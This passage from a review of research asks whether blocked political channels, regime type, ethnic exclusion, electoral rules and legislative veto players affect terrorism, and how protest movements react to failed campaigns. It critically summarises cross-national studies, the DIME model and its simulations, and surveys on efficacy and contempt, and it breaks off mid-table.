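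Findings also depend on the period studied. Gaibulloev and colleagues suspect that studies ending before 2000 found more terrorism in democracies partly because left-wing groups, many of which operated in democracies, dominated those decades. *Terrorism and Democracy* (Chenoweth, 2013) presents preliminary evidence that terrorism may have become more common in nondemocratic countries since September 11, 2001. *Ethnic economic inequality and fatalities from terrorism*, a study of 130 countries from 2001 to 2018, finds that those with more political freedom tended to suffer less from terrorism.

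Part of the disagreement may also come from treating all democracies, or all dictatorships, as alike. *Freedom of Expression and Terror* (2020) reports that free expression varies considerably among regimes of the same broad type, and that freedom of discussion in particular is associated with less terrorism. This association is a problem for the strategic argument that such freedoms help terrorists.

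### Differences among dictatorships

*Terrorism in dictatorships* (Aksoy, Carter and Wright, 2012) found that, among dictatorships, terrorist groups were most likely to emerge where there were opposition parties but no elected legislature. These regimes also had the most attacks later on. Aksoy, Carter and Wright argue that parties make it easier for opponents to act together, and that a legislature can turn that capacity into support for the government, while opponents who have parties but no legislature are organized without a lawful place to act.

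This version of the blocked-channel explanation is more precise because it requires both a closed channel and people organized enough to resent it. It helps explain why the most closed dictatorships don't necessarily have the most terrorism. But a legislature in a dictatorship may have little power over policy. If it works by giving opposition politicians salaries and status, it may buy them off without doing much about anyone else's grievances.

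Wilson and Piazza (2013), in *Autocracies and Terrorism*, compared types of government, including military regimes, single-party regimes and democracies, using data on 161 countries from 1970 to 2006. They argue that governments control dissent best when they can both use force and co-opt potential opponents with rewards and positions. In their view, single-party regimes can do both, while military regimes have plenty of force but few positions to offer, and democracies can include their critics but face limits on force.

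The odds of having no domestic terrorism in a given year were about 2.8 times as high for single-party regimes as for military regimes, and about 6.5 times as high as for democracies. Where terrorism was possible, the estimates imply about 36 percent fewer attacks under single-party rule than under military rule. The main results did not change when parties and legislatures were added to the analysis to check the explanation that Aksoy and colleagues prefer.

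However, Wilson and Piazza could not measure coercion and co-optation directly, so they inferred them from the type of regime. Their account does not easily explain the monarchies in their data, because those that had terrorism had even fewer attacks than single-party states. And if a ruling party prevents terrorism by handing out jobs while its police watch everyone else, that does not show that access to policy prevents terrorism.

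*Restricting Opposition in Elections and Terrorist Violence* argues that excluding some opponents from elections can reduce terrorism. It proposes that open elections threaten extremists by drawing their supporters into moderate politics, so the extremists use violence to disrupt the elections. Barring some opponents may weaken public support for the opposition as a whole and leave it less able to turn to terrorism. The paper expects these effects mostly in nondemocracies.

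### Excluded ethnic groups

Ethnic exclusion allows a more direct test because researchers can identify the people the state shuts out. In *Ethnic Groups, Political Exclusion and Domestic Terrorism*, Choi and Piazza (2017) studied 130 countries from 1981 to 2005. Countries that excluded some ethnic groups from power were significantly more likely to have domestic attacks. Exclusion was also a more consistent predictor than general repression or economic discrimination.

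A country-level result like this doesn't show that the excluded people carried out the attacks. Gleditsch and Polo (2016), in *Ethnic inclusion, democracy, and terrorism*, therefore linked terrorist organizations to the ethnic groups they claimed to represent. Only 18 percent of the ethnic groups in their data were linked to any recorded terrorism. The share was over a third, though still a minority, among groups that had faced active discrimination.

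Discrimination almost doubled the expected number of attacks per year. Groups with a share of national power or regional autonomy had about 38 percent fewer expected attacks than groups with neither. Both relationships held when Gleditsch and Polo compared groups with themselves over time. The results for democracy were less stable. Democracy was associated with more ethnic terrorism in the model without fixed effects and with less when they added them, but the second result lost statistical significance in one version that also adjusted for the year.

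Among groups with a history of terrorism whose position had improved or could have improved, expected attacks fell by almost 40 percent when active discrimination ended. Gaining a share of power or autonomy was also associated with fewer attacks, but this estimate was not statistically significant. The difference matters because Crenshaw distinguished discrimination against a minority from exclusion from politics. Ending discrimination removes a grievance directly, so attacks might fall even if the group has no more influence over policy than before.

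Terrorism may also sometimes start to decline before the concession. Although Gleditsch and Polo think it implausible that governments make concessions because they expect less terrorism, a government might well wait until an armed group is tired and ready to negotiate. Some of the later decline would then have happened anyway.

The process can be slow, as it was in Corsica. France gave the island its own assembly in 1982 and more powers in 1991, but the main separatist organization, the FLNC, stayed active through the 2000s and declared a ceasefire only in 2014. Gleditsch and Polo also found some evidence that splinter groups attacked more often after concessions, even as the total number of attacks fell. Their definition of a splinter group was crude, though, because it covered every organization that appeared after the first one recorded for an ethnic group, including the FLNC.

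### Attacks that never reach the data

Researchers usually learn about attacks from news reports, and dictatorships control the news. If two countries each have ten attacks, and reporters cover nine in the free country and three in the censored one, the free country will seem to have three times as much terrorism. But Gaibulloev and colleagues note that autocrats may also exaggerate attacks to justify a crackdown. Adjusting for media freedom did not change their main results, though a broad rating of press freedom doesn't show how many attacks went unreported.

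Censorship could explain the whole 77 percent gap between autocracies and anocracies only if an attack in an autocracy were less than a quarter as likely to enter the database as one in an anocracy. Censorship may be that severe in a few countries, such as North Korea, but it seems unlikely to be on average. Less severe censorship could still explain much of the gap.

Country fixed effects solve this problem only if censorship stays constant. When a dictatorship opens up, its newspapers may start to report attacks they would once have ignored, so recorded terrorism can rise even if actual terrorism doesn't. This could exaggerate the rise on the autocratic side of the inverted U. It is less likely to explain the decline on the democratic side, where the press usually becomes freer as attacks decrease. Lott and colleagues found that recorded terrorism increased in autocracies that became more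 autocratic and decreased in backsliding democracies. The increase is more convincing, because tighter censorship would hide attacks and could account for part of the decrease.

### From countries to people

Suppose two countries each have ten million people. One excludes a minority of a million people and has 12 attacks, while the other excludes nobody and has 4. Exclusion seems to triple the amount of terrorism. But if members of the majority carried out 11 of the 12 attacks, the rate is 1.2 per million in the majority and 1 per million in the minority. The excluded people are slightly less likely to attack anyone. (All these numbers are invented.)

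Eubank and Weinberg cite 588 bombings, shootings and assaults between 1955 and 1971 by the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists who wanted to stop racial integration in the American South. Black southerners were the people shut out of politics, while the attackers belonged to the group that had long held power and were objecting to others gaining rights.

Data on ethnic groups avoid part of this problem, but they still describe organizations that claim to act for a whole group. Members of these organizations may have joined out of loyalty or for revenge, and lone attackers may not appear in the data. Hansen, Nemeth and Mauslein (2020), in *Ethnic political exclusion and terrorism*, studied areas within countries, on the theory that exclusion leads to violence mainly where local conditions make people aware of competition between groups.

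Surveys provide data on individuals, but they measure attitudes instead of attacks. *Rethinking democracy and terrorism*, which uses British survey data, argues that researchers might reconcile the conflicting results on democracy by studying how individuals see the political system. *Radicalization in Context*, a 2026 preprint that compares several countries, finds that people were more likely to justify terrorism when they faced material hardship or held authoritarian and exclusionary views, but that these patterns varied by country. An average across countries may therefore be a poor guide to why people in a particular country justify terrorism.

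## Within democracies, do voting rules and legislative deadlock make a difference?

Nearly every adult in a democracy may vote, campaign and lobby, so outright exclusion probably explains little of why some democracies have more terrorism than others. But democracies differ in how easily a small party can win seats, and in how many people and bodies must agree to change a law. If blocked channels lead to terrorism, it should be more common in democracies that keep small parties out of parliament and in those where laws rarely change.

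### Veto players and fatal attacks

*Veto players and terror* (Young and Dugan, 2011) is the closest test of the claim that deadlock breeds terrorism. It borrows the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed to change policy, from George Tsebelis, who used it to compare countries by how easily policy can change instead of by type of constitution. The United States, for example, gains a veto player when different parties control the presidency and Congress, even though its constitution stays the same. Policy also changes more easily when veto players want similar things, so five who agree may pass a law more easily than two who disagree.

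Young and Dugan treat terrorism as a calculated way to change policy, so they expect more of it where lawful politics is easy to take part in but unlikely to work. They therefore predicted more attacks in countries with more veto players, the people or institutions that can block a change in policy. They expect less terrorism in repressive countries, where the groups that survive usually have enough support to fight an insurgency instead.

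Young and Dugan tested this on 115 countries from 1975 to 1997, using the Global Terrorism Database. They counted only fatal attacks, because deaths are harder for governments to hide. They took their counts of veto players from an existing database, which gives every autocracy a count of one. To distinguish between autocracies, they added one veto player if there was a legislature, another if the legislature had at least two parties, and another if the dictator was a civilian, because civilian dictators have to worry about the military.

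Each additional veto player was associated with 22 percent more fatal attacks by people from the country itself. For an otherwise average country, the model predicts about one such attack a year if there is one veto player and just over four if there are seven. This relationship is substantial but much smaller than the one for war, which was associated with an increase of more than 1,300 percent.

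The result is much weaker among democracies. When Young and Dugan removed the other countries, the coefficient for all fatal attacks fell to about a third of its size and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). It corresponds to about 7 percent more attacks per veto player, with a plausible range from 2 percent fewer to 17 percent more. The drop in sample size from 2,147 country-years to 742 could explain the lost significance, as Young and Dugan argue, but it doesn't explain why the estimate shrank. About two-thirds of the original sample came from outside democracies, where extra veto players often meant that a dictator tolerated a legislature and some parties. The main result may partly reflect the difference between very closed dictatorships and looser ones, which has little to do with deadlock.

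If deadlock causes terrorism, the relationship between veto players and terrorism should be weaker for attacks by foreigners, who have no particular reason to care whether the local parliament is stuck. In the Global Terrorism Database it was almost the same, at 23 percent more fatal attacks per veto player, so something else about countries with many veto players may attract attacks. But when Young and Dugan switched to ITERATE, a database of transnational attacks that includes nonfatal ones, the relationship almost disappeared. They could not tell whether the difference came from the kinds of attack included or from how the two databases record attacks. Another common index of political constraints also gave insignificant results in many of their models.

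Young and Dugan illustrate the argument with Canada and France, where it is equally easy to take part in politics. France, which at times had as many as ten veto players, averaged six fatal attacks a year from 1970 to 1997, while Canada, with about half the population, averaged less than one. They suggest that Quebec's separatists had a realistic prospect of change, since they obtained a referendum on sovereignty in 1995 and narrowly lost it. But Quebec's own government called that referendum, which makes it a better example of regional self-government than of a national government with few veto players. The province's main terrorist group had also given up violence more than 20 years before the vote, in the early 1970s.

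They also point out that fatal attacks in the United States rose from three to six in 1981, when Ronald Reagan's election increased the number of veto players from four to five. Their own estimate predicts less than one extra attack, and numbers this small can easily double by chance.

Chenoweth (2012) objects in *Is Terrorism Still a Democratic Phenomenon?* that the number of veto players in a country changes little, while the number of attacks often swings widely. Italy had many veto players throughout the postwar decades, but terrorism there rose and fell sharply. The attackers in Italy also objected to the center-right government's actions rather than its failure to act.

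The point about motives is more damaging because, if Italian terrorists were angry about existing policies, a count of veto players doesn't measure their grievance. The point about timing is weaker, since a condition that barely changes can still raise the average number of attacks, even if it doesn't explain when they happen. Young and Dugan make much the same point about timing against Li's rival theory that constraints on the executive hamper the police. They note that American presidents faced equally tight constraints throughout the period, while attacks varied. If that is a good objection to Li's theory, it should also count against their own theory about veto players.

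The count of veto players also doesn't measure deadlock directly. A government of five parties that broadly agree may pass laws regularly, while a president and a hostile legislature may pass almost none. The count doesn't show whether any of the attackers had wanted a law that the veto players blocked, either.

### Voting rules and new terrorist groups

Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. How closely seats match votes depends on district magnitude, the number of seats each district fills. In a country with 100 seats, a party with 8 percent support, spread evenly, would win eight seats if the whole country were one district. With 100 single-seat districts, it would probably win none, because a bigger party would beat it everywhere. It would probably also win none with 20 districts of five seats, even if each district divided its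 seats proportionally.

Aksoy and Carter (2012) asked in *Electoral Institutions and the Emergence of Terrorist Groups* whether voting rules affect the formation of terrorist groups in democracies. They separated within-system groups, which want particular policies changed, from anti-system groups, which want to overthrow the regime and government. A fair chance of winning seats should appeal more to within-system groups, because they can pursue their goals through legislation.

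They found that new within-system groups were significantly less likely to emerge in democracies with proportional representation and larger districts. Neither feature was related to whether anti-system groups emerged. The result for within-system groups held when they adjusted for each country's fixed characteristics, and when they removed countries with unusually large or small districts one at a time. This is better evidence for the blocked-channel explanation than the count of veto players, because the relationship appears only among the groups that should care about access.

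France shows how much voting rules can matter to a marginal party. President François Mitterrand introduced proportional representation for the 1986 election, and the far-right National Front entered the National Assembly. France reversed the change before the 1988 election, and the party lost almost all its seats. Aksoy and Carter note that the National Front was not comparable to an anti-system terrorist group, since it worked within the French political system.

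However, some of the groups that Aksoy and Carter classify as within-system fit their theory poorly. In one of their two datasets, which covers many countries, groups that wanted policy changes account for most of the result, as the theory requires. The other dataset, which covers 16 West European countries, includes 102 "state defence" groups and only 18 groups that wanted regional autonomy. State defence groups use violence to protect the existing state from people they see as its enemies. Few of them are asking for a reform that parliament has refused, so it is hard to see why more seats for small parties would discourage them. The European result therefore provides little evidence about people whose demands the political system has blocked.

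The lack of a relationship for anti-system groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because too few groups or poor data could hide a real relationship.

If proportional representation reduces terrorism by offering militants a place in parliament, they should be more likely to contest elections where it exists. Bogaards cites one study that found permissive electoral systems do not encourage militant groups to become political parties, and another that found no evidence that the electoral system affects whether terrorist groups take part in elections. Both studies concern existing groups, so voting rules might still matter earlier, when people with a grievance are deciding whether to start a party or an armed cell.

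### Attacks before elections

In *Elections and the timing of terrorist attacks*, Aksoy argues that an approaching election gives every political group a reason to become more active, and that groups with little chance of winning seats may turn to violence. She studied attacks in Western European democracies between 1950 and 2004. She measured each country's effective threshold, roughly the share of the vote a party needs to win a seat, and examined how attacks within each country changed as elections approached.

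| Effective threshold | Predicted attacks per month, six months before an election | Predicted attacks in the election month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2.99 | 3.17 | 6% |
| 35 | 4.05 | 4.39 | 8% |

Aksoy found that attacks rose significantly before elections only where the threshold was above 30. At very low thresholds, attacks fell slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant.

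The increase is small, about one extra attack in the election month for every three elections at a threshold of 35. Countries with thresholds above 30 elect one member per district. In Western Europe these are mainly Britain and France, so the finding may depend on the particular conflicts of two countries. Aksoy opens with the example of Turkey, where a party needed 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. That rule is harsh by European standards, but her estimates show no significant increase at a threshold of 10.

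The timing also has other explanations. Journalists and politicians pay more attention to an attack just before an election, and some groups may want to disrupt the vote or change its result. Groups could have these motives even where political channels are open. But the motives would also apply in countries with low thresholds, where Aksoy found no increase. This is the best reason to take her explanation seriously.

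### Small parties and rival groups

Foster, Braithwaite and Sobek (2012), in *There Can Be No Compromise*, argue that proportional representation can turn small minorities into legitimate but insignificant political actors, and that this leads to militancy. Supporters of these minorities have representation in parliament but see little response to their demands. In the paper's data, which cover all democracies from 1975 to 2007, proportional representation was more strongly associated with domestic terrorism in more ethnically divided democracies. Attacks also increased with the number of small parties in the legislature.

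This appears to contradict Aksoy and Carter, but they studied the emergence of new groups, while Foster and colleagues counted attacks, and a single established group can carry out hundreds. Proportional representation could discourage some people from forming new groups but do nothing to stop an established one in a divided country. Li also found somewhat less terrorism under proportional representation, but only for transnational attacks.

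The causation in Foster and colleagues' result may also run partly in the other direction, since deeply divided countries sometimes adopt proportional representation because they have had violent conflict. The democracies with the largest districts in their data include Israel, Lebanon and Colombia, which have had terrorism for many reasons besides their voting rules.

They also tested an index of disproportionality, which measures the gap between parties' shares of the vote and their shares of seats. This is a fairly direct measure of how far an electoral system shuts out small parties, and it had no significant relationship with domestic terrorism.

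Chenoweth (2006), in *The Inadvertent Effects of Democracy on Terrorist Group Emergence*, offers a different reason why open politics might produce violence. In a democracy, thousands of groups compete for the attention of voters and officials, who can deal with only a few issues at a time. Chenoweth argues that when one group gains attention through violence, its rivals fear losing their place on the agenda and may turn to violence too. Opposing groups have the most reason to respond. Italy had neofascist terrorists as well as the left-wing Red Brigades, and loyalist paramilitaries in Northern Ireland fought the Irish Republican Army.

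Chenoweth tested this on 119 countries from 1975 to 1997 and found that more terrorist groups emerged where there was more competition between groups. The main measure of competition was the number of ideologies among a country's terrorist groups divided by the number of groups. A country with two groups and two ideologies scores the maximum of 1, while a country with ten groups and five ideologies scores 0.5, even though the second seems to have more rivals. The measure also requires existing terrorist groups, so it cannot explain why the first one formed.

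The study also found preliminary evidence of a U-shaped curve, the reverse of the one Gaibulloev and colleagues found, with the most new groups in the most and least competitive political systems. A later version, Chenoweth (2010), reports preliminary support for the competition argument using data on transnational attacks. By 2012, Chenoweth was pointing out problems with the argument. China and many former Soviet republics have a good deal of protest but little terrorism, and if competition drove groups to outdo one another, attacks should keep escalating instead of rising and falling.

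If Chenoweth's argument is even partly right, some campaigners can speak freely but must compete with many others to be heard.

### The claim of a sixfold difference

Arend Lijphart divides democracies into two broad types. Consensus democracies, such as Switzerland and Belgium, spread power through coalition governments and proportional representation. Majoritarian ones, such as Britain and Barbados, concentrate it, usually in a single governing party. Matt Qvortrup and Lijphart compared 36 established democracies between 1985 and 2010 and reported that a fatal attack by a domestic terrorist group was six times more likely in a majoritarian democracy. If correct, this finding would be a strong argument for sharing power.

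Bogaards checked which countries had experienced such attacks. Lijphart's list included 15 of the 17 majoritarian democracies but only two of the 19 consensus democracies. When Bogaards recoded the countries using Qvortrup and Lijphart's rules, the list included seven majoritarian democracies (41 percent) and nine consensus democracies (47 percent). He then reran their analysis with the corrected data, and the relationship between type of democracy and attacks was no longer statistically significant.

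Qvortrup and Lijphart wrongly counted some cases as domestic terrorism, including the death of a housing minister in the Bahamas in what the media described as a kidnapping and robbery, and a 1990 attack in Botswana by South African security forces. They also left out the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders in Germany, and the Red Brigades' later killings in Italy.

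Bogaards also had to judge which countries to count as having had an attack. He included the Netherlands because of the Hofstad group, which scholars disagree about, and Norway because of one death that the database attributes to a named neo-Nazi gang. Without those two cases, the count would be seven of the 19 consensus democracies, or 37 percent, still close to the majoritarian figure. The relationship also disappeared when he extended the period to 1970–2015, and when he used most of the other available databases. One dataset on Western Europe gave a marginally significant result, but only when he included Spain.

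The type of democracy may still make a difference. With only 36 countries, a moderate effect could easily be missed, and a yes-or-no measure counts Norway's single death the same as the hundreds in India. Bogaards also criticizes Qvortrup and Lijphart for never measuring grievances or political representation, although both are essential to their theory. But the claim of a sixfold difference is wrong and can't be used as evidence that electoral reform prevents terrorism.

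Countries that changed their voting rules provide little evidence. New Zealand moved to a more proportional system in the 1990s, but it had no such attacks to reduce. Northern Ireland adopted proportional representation as part of a peace settlement that also guaranteed power-sharing, so nobody can isolate the effect of the voting rules.

### Wider access and more vetoes

Proportional representation usually gives more groups a voice, but it often leads to coalition governments, in which several parties have to agree on each law. It can therefore improve access while making deadlock more likely. If a change in voting rules replaces a one-party government with a three-party coalition and adds two veto players, Young and Dugan's main estimate implies about 49 percent more fatal attacks, and their estimate for democracies about 15 percent more. Aksoy and Carter's results suggest that the same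 reform would lead to fewer new within-system groups.

A simple model shows why the overall effect on a lawful campaign is unclear. Suppose a group wants one new law. Somebody in parliament has to take up the demand, and then every veto player has to accept it. Assume that each veto player has a 50 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others. All the numbers are invented.

| Political system | Chance that somebody takes up the demand | Veto players | Chance that it becomes law |
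|---|---|---|---|
| Single-seat districts, one-party government | 5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Single-seat districts, president and two chambers | 5% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Proportional representation, two-party coalition | 40% | 2 | 10% |
| Proportional representation, three-party coalition | 40% | 3 | 5% |
| Proportional representation, five-party coalition | 40% | 5 | 1.25% |

Proportional representation helps the group until the coalition grows too large. The worst result comes from a system like that of the United States, which combines single-seat districts with several veto players.

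In practice, veto players' decisions depend on one another, since parties choose coalition partners they can work with and trade favors. Trading may help a group that cares about only one issue, because it can support its partners on everything else in return for the one law it wants, while a party with many demands has less to trade. But the single-issue group's bargain fails if another partner cannot accept that law.

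Where the group's supporters live also matters. If they make up 8 percent of voters everywhere, they probably won't have a party of their own under single-seat districts and will have to persuade a large party to adopt their cause. If most of them live in a few districts, they may win seats under either system.

Whether deadlock helps a group that wants to stop an activity depends on whether that activity needs official approval. When a company needs several public bodies to approve a power plant, its opponents only have to persuade one of them to refuse. When the activity is already legal, as most AI development is in the United States, deadlock lets it continue, and people who want to restrain it need every veto player to agree to a new law. The same legislature can seem closed to one side and reassuringly cautious to the other, so researchers cannot tell from the number of veto players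 which side has the grievance.

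## What do supporters do after a lawful campaign fails?

Psychologists have studied what people do after a campaign they cared about fails, mostly by asking supporters of a cause to imagine that a protest had failed. This evidence is more direct than comparisons between countries, which can't show how individuals respond. Psychologists distinguish conventional action, such as petitions, lobbying and peaceful demonstrations, from radical action, which is any tactic outside accepted norms, including civil disobedience and sabotage. Radical action is a much broader category than terrorism, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

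### Four responses to failure

Winnifred Louis, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and colleagues introduced the DIME model in *The volatility of collective action* (2020). Her colleagues included Fathali Moghaddam, who devised the staircase to terrorism. DIME stands for the four responses to failure that the model predicts: disidentification, innovation, moralization and energization.

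Suppose the council rejects the residents' proposed limits on data centers. Some residents stop thinking of themselves as part of the campaign and leave it (disidentification). Others change tactics (innovation). Still others come to see the cause as a more serious moral matter (moralization) and put more effort into what they were already doing (energization).

Supporters move from lawful politics to radical action only through innovation, but they can also move back to lawful politics that way. For example, a resident who has only signed petitions might innovate by blocking a road, and one who has already blocked roads might innovate by hiring a lawyer.

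*Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson et al., 2022) tested the model in nine experiments with 1,663 participants. They included American opponents of shale gas mining, Irish people on both sides of the abortion debate and Australian supporters of marriage equality (Dolan, 2022, *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*). Each participant read a randomly assigned scenario in which they had taken part in a protest for their cause. The protest was either conventional or radical, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I intend to join protests chaining myself to farming equipment."

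People who read about a failure had stronger intentions to take radical action than people who read about a success. They also felt less attached to the movement but more convinced that it should redouble its efforts. People became more inclined to innovate after a conventional protest failed, but less inclined after a radical one failed.

Louis told Dolan that the effect of failure on radical intentions was small and varied considerably between movements. In some cases failure had no radicalizing effect, and the researchers could not consistently identify why. Louis suspects the effect depends on what people expected, whom they blame for the failure and which tactics their fellow supporters find acceptable.

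Because the experiments compared failure with success, the results don't show that failure alone made anyone more radical. The same difference would appear if success made people less radical and failure had no effect. A failed protest also differs from a closed channel, since participants could reasonably think the next protest might work.

A real defeat produced a similar split among opponents of marriage equality in Australia, who lost a national postal vote in 2017. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* used data from before and after the debate. The 419 opponents divided into four groups, whose responses ranged from resigned acceptance to renewed commitment, while the 420 supporters became more united. Because the vote was fair, this is evidence about defeat rather than exclusion or capture. It still suggests that people on the losing side respond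 to real failures in different ways.

People who leave can change a movement even if nobody who stays changes their mind. In a hypothetical movement of 1,000 members, 50 favor radical action. If a defeat leads 500 of the others to leave, the radical share doubles to 10 percent. *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization* (Onursal and Hobbs, 2025) argues that moderates, when there are enough of them, make more radical participants less willing to escalate, and data on real protests supported the theory's predictions. A movement that loses its moderates may therefore also lose a restraint on its radicals. In the experiments, however, failure led to more disidentification among people who had imagined taking radical action, so the radicals might be the first to leave.

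### A simulation of repeated failure

Participants in the experiments imagined a single failure, but real campaigns may fail for years. Louis and colleagues also used computer simulations to study repeated failure. They report "tipping points" beyond which failure promotes radicalization and undermines support for democracy. Simulated protesters strongly supported democracy overall, but their support began to erode when authorities consistently ignored conventional protest. These tipping points depend on the simulation's rules for how people react to each new failure, and nobody has observed them in an actual movement.

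*Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed simulation built from the same experimental data. It follows 1,000 protesters, connected in an artificial social network, for 10,000 rounds. All start out active and conventional, and each has a score from 0 to 100 for disidentification (*D*), innovation (*I*), moralization (*M*) and energization (*E*).

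In each round, an authority signals that the protest has failed, with probability *p*, or that it has succeeded. Everyone accepts a success, but protesters can privately reinterpret a failure. A protester might decide, for example, that the campaign didn't change the law but did build a movement. The protester does this if

(100 − D)/100 × Z > F

where *Z* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *F* sets how hard it is to see failure as success. At the start, the average protester has a *D* of 25. If *F* is 0.2, this protester has a 73 percent chance of reinterpreting a failure. If *F* is 0.8, the chance is zero, and even the most committed protester, with a *D* of 0, has only a 20 percent chance.

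Protesters then compare views with their contacts. Someone who still sees a failure changes their mind if the share of their contacts who see a success exceeds a threshold, φ. This can happen over several rounds of discussion, so one person's optimism can spread.

Finally, the protesters' four scores change depending on what they believe happened and which tactics they favor. A protester becomes inactive if *D* is higher than the average of the other three scores. They switch between conventional and radical tactics if *I* is higher than the average of *M* and *E*. The average protester starts with an *I* of about 17, an *M* of 58 and an *E* of 67, so they stay active and keep using conventional tactics.

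Thomas and colleagues compared two extreme cases. In the first, the authority signaled failure only 20 percent of the time, and protesters found it easy to reinterpret failure (*F* and φ were both 0.2). A conventional movement survived. At the end, 48 percent of protesters were inactive but favored conventional tactics, 31 percent were active and alternated between conventional and radical tactics, and 14 percent were active and favored conventional tactics.

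In the second case, the authority signaled failure 80 percent of the time and protesters found failure hard to reinterpret (*F* and φ were both 0.8). This left 79 percent of them inactive but inclined toward radical tactics, a condition Thomas and colleagues call latent radicalism. Another 14 percent kept protesting conventionally.

Radical action is less common in the second case than in the first. If half of the alternating protesters in the first case use radical tactics at any one time, they make up about 15 percent of the population. In the second case, no more than 7 percent could be using them, because everyone else is either inactive or conventional. Protesters who were active and consistently radical did not exceed 4 percent in any simulation. An authority that ignores a movement would therefore see mostly inactivity, at least until something brought the inactive radicals back.

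Thomas and colleagues think this could explain uprisings that seem to start without warning, such as the one in Cairo's Tahrir Square in 2011. But the model includes no event that could set off an uprising, so it doesn't show that the inactive radicals would ever act.

The model's coefficients help explain why so many people end up in this condition. The table shows the average change per round that the coefficients imply for two of the scores, leaving out a small random addition.

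| Tactics the protester favors | Perceived outcome | Change in disidentification | Change in innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Success | −9.0 | −1.3 |
| Conventional | Failure | −5.7 | +2.0 |
| Radical | Success | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Radical | Failure | +10.3 | −2.0 |

In the model, conventional protesters on average become more attached to the movement even after a failure, though by less than after a success. Radical protesters on average become less attached even after a success. When the authority is unresponsive, failure therefore doesn't usually drive conventional protesters straight out of the movement. Most of those who leave have first switched to radical tactics. Once they are inactive, each further failure makes them less likely to switch back, and these inactive radicals accumulate over thousands of rounds. By definition, each of them has taken radical action at least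 once.

The result is less general than it sounds because the simulation takes the effect of radical tactics on attachment from volunteers who read about one imaginary protest, then applies it up to 10,000 times. Real people might get used to failure, or they might become more attached to a radical group as they share risks with its members, as Crenshaw describes in underground organizations.

When *p* and *F* were both at least 0.55, more than 60 percent of protesters became inactive radicals, and up to 87 percent did in some simulations. But when protesters could easily reinterpret failure, latent radicalism did not emerge even if the authority nearly always signaled failure. Discussion could also prevent it. With a failure rate of 85 percent and moderate difficulty in private reinterpretation, there was little latent radicalism if a fifth of a protester's contacts were enough to persuade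 them, but a great deal if four-fifths were needed.

In *DIMESim*, Thomas, Ye and colleagues say the change from one outcome to the other is often abrupt. If real movements behaved this way, a small fall in responsiveness could greatly affect a movement near the threshold but hardly affect one far from it. That might be one reason the experiments found such different effects in different movements.

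The model supports the idea that perceived closure matters separately from actual closure, but this follows from its assumption that protesters respond only to what they believe happened. It also doesn't distinguish protesters who have noticed real partial progress from those who are fooling themselves. Reinterpretation is probably easier for some causes than others. Having built a movement is much more comforting to people who expect to campaign for decades than to people who think they have two years.

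The simulation by Thomas and colleagues leaves out several features of real politics, including leaders, opposing movements and any downside to taking action. Police never arrest anyone, and no new supporters join. Every protester can reach the authority, which either grants the demand or doesn't. The simulation is therefore about the authority's responsiveness, and we can learn little from it about people who have no access at all.

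### The "nothing to lose" idea

Some psychologists propose that people take radical action when they think their group can't win by other means and so has little to lose, an idea close to the blocked-channel explanation. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) tested this proposal in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, using three surveys that measured efficacy, the belief that one's group can bring about change.

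The first survey asked 332 German students about their protests against tuition fees. Students who thought they could win were more willing to demonstrate and sign petitions, while those who thought they couldn't were slightly more willing to use violence. But nearly all the students were unwilling to use violence, so the result about violence depends on small differences at the very bottom of the scale.

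The survey also asked about disruptive but nonviolent tactics, such as blocking university buildings and roads. Students who thought they could win were, if anything, more willing to use these, although the relationship fell just short of statistical significance. The German students' answers suggest that hope of winning may go with less willingness to use violence but more willingness to disrupt. This matters for the experiments by Louis and colleagues, because chaining oneself to farming equipment is much more like blocking a building than like attacking someone.

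In the second survey, of Muslim students at a university in India, efficacy was not significantly related to support for violence. The third survey covered 466 British Muslims and concerned British foreign policy. Political efficacy was measured with statements about whether votes decide how the country is run, whether respondents felt well represented and whether they could rely on the government to do the right thing. People with low political efficacy were more supportive of violence against Western military forces in Muslim countries, but not of violence against civilians. Attacks on soldiers in a war zone are at the edge of what counts as terrorism, so the survey offers the least support for the idea in the case of violence that is most clearly terrorism.

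Contempt had a more consistent relationship with violence than efficacy did. In all three surveys, people who felt more contempt for their opponents, or about the situation they objected to, were more willing to use violence or more supportive of it. Anger mostly went with lawful protest instead, which is awkward for theories like Gurr's that trace violence to anger. (It was also associated with support for attacks on military targets in the British survey.)

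Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to develop contempt for someone when their past anger had changed nothing and they felt they had little control over that person. Supporters of a campaign that authorities ignore for years might move from anger to contempt in the same way. This is a plausible route from blocked political channels to violence, but each survey measured everything at one time, so it could not show anger turning into contempt. People who already favored violence might also have described their opponents as contemptible, or lawful politics as hopeless, to justify it.

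Later research gives the idea only patchy support. *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* (2025) finds little consistent evidence for it. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* (2025) reports that some studies link radical action to high group efficacy and others to low group efficacy.

How studies measure efficacy may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who agrees that "students are strong as a group" could be thinking of petitions or of occupations. Few studies have asked separately how well people think each tactic works. In one that did, Palestinians who thought confrontational action put effective pressure on Israel were more willing to take part in it, whether or not they thought other methods worked too. The same research found that some people may be drawn to aggressive action they consider unpromising if peaceful action seems useless.

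The Palestinian result shows why violence can appeal to people even when lawful channels are open. It also fits the earlier three-option example, in which a person compares the prospects of violence, lawful action and giving up. If perceived success matters this much, an attack that seems to work could attract imitators even where lawful politics is open. Likewise, evidence that violence harms a cause might discourage its use as much as a new lawful route would.

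### Efficacy, trust and injustice

A survey of a single group can easily give unusual results, so it helps to combine surveys. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from 20 countries in the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It distinguished between approval of political violence, willingness to take part in it, and actual violent behavior. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

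| Belief or experience | Approval | Willingness | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political efficacy | −0.05 (not significant) | Not significant | No estimate |
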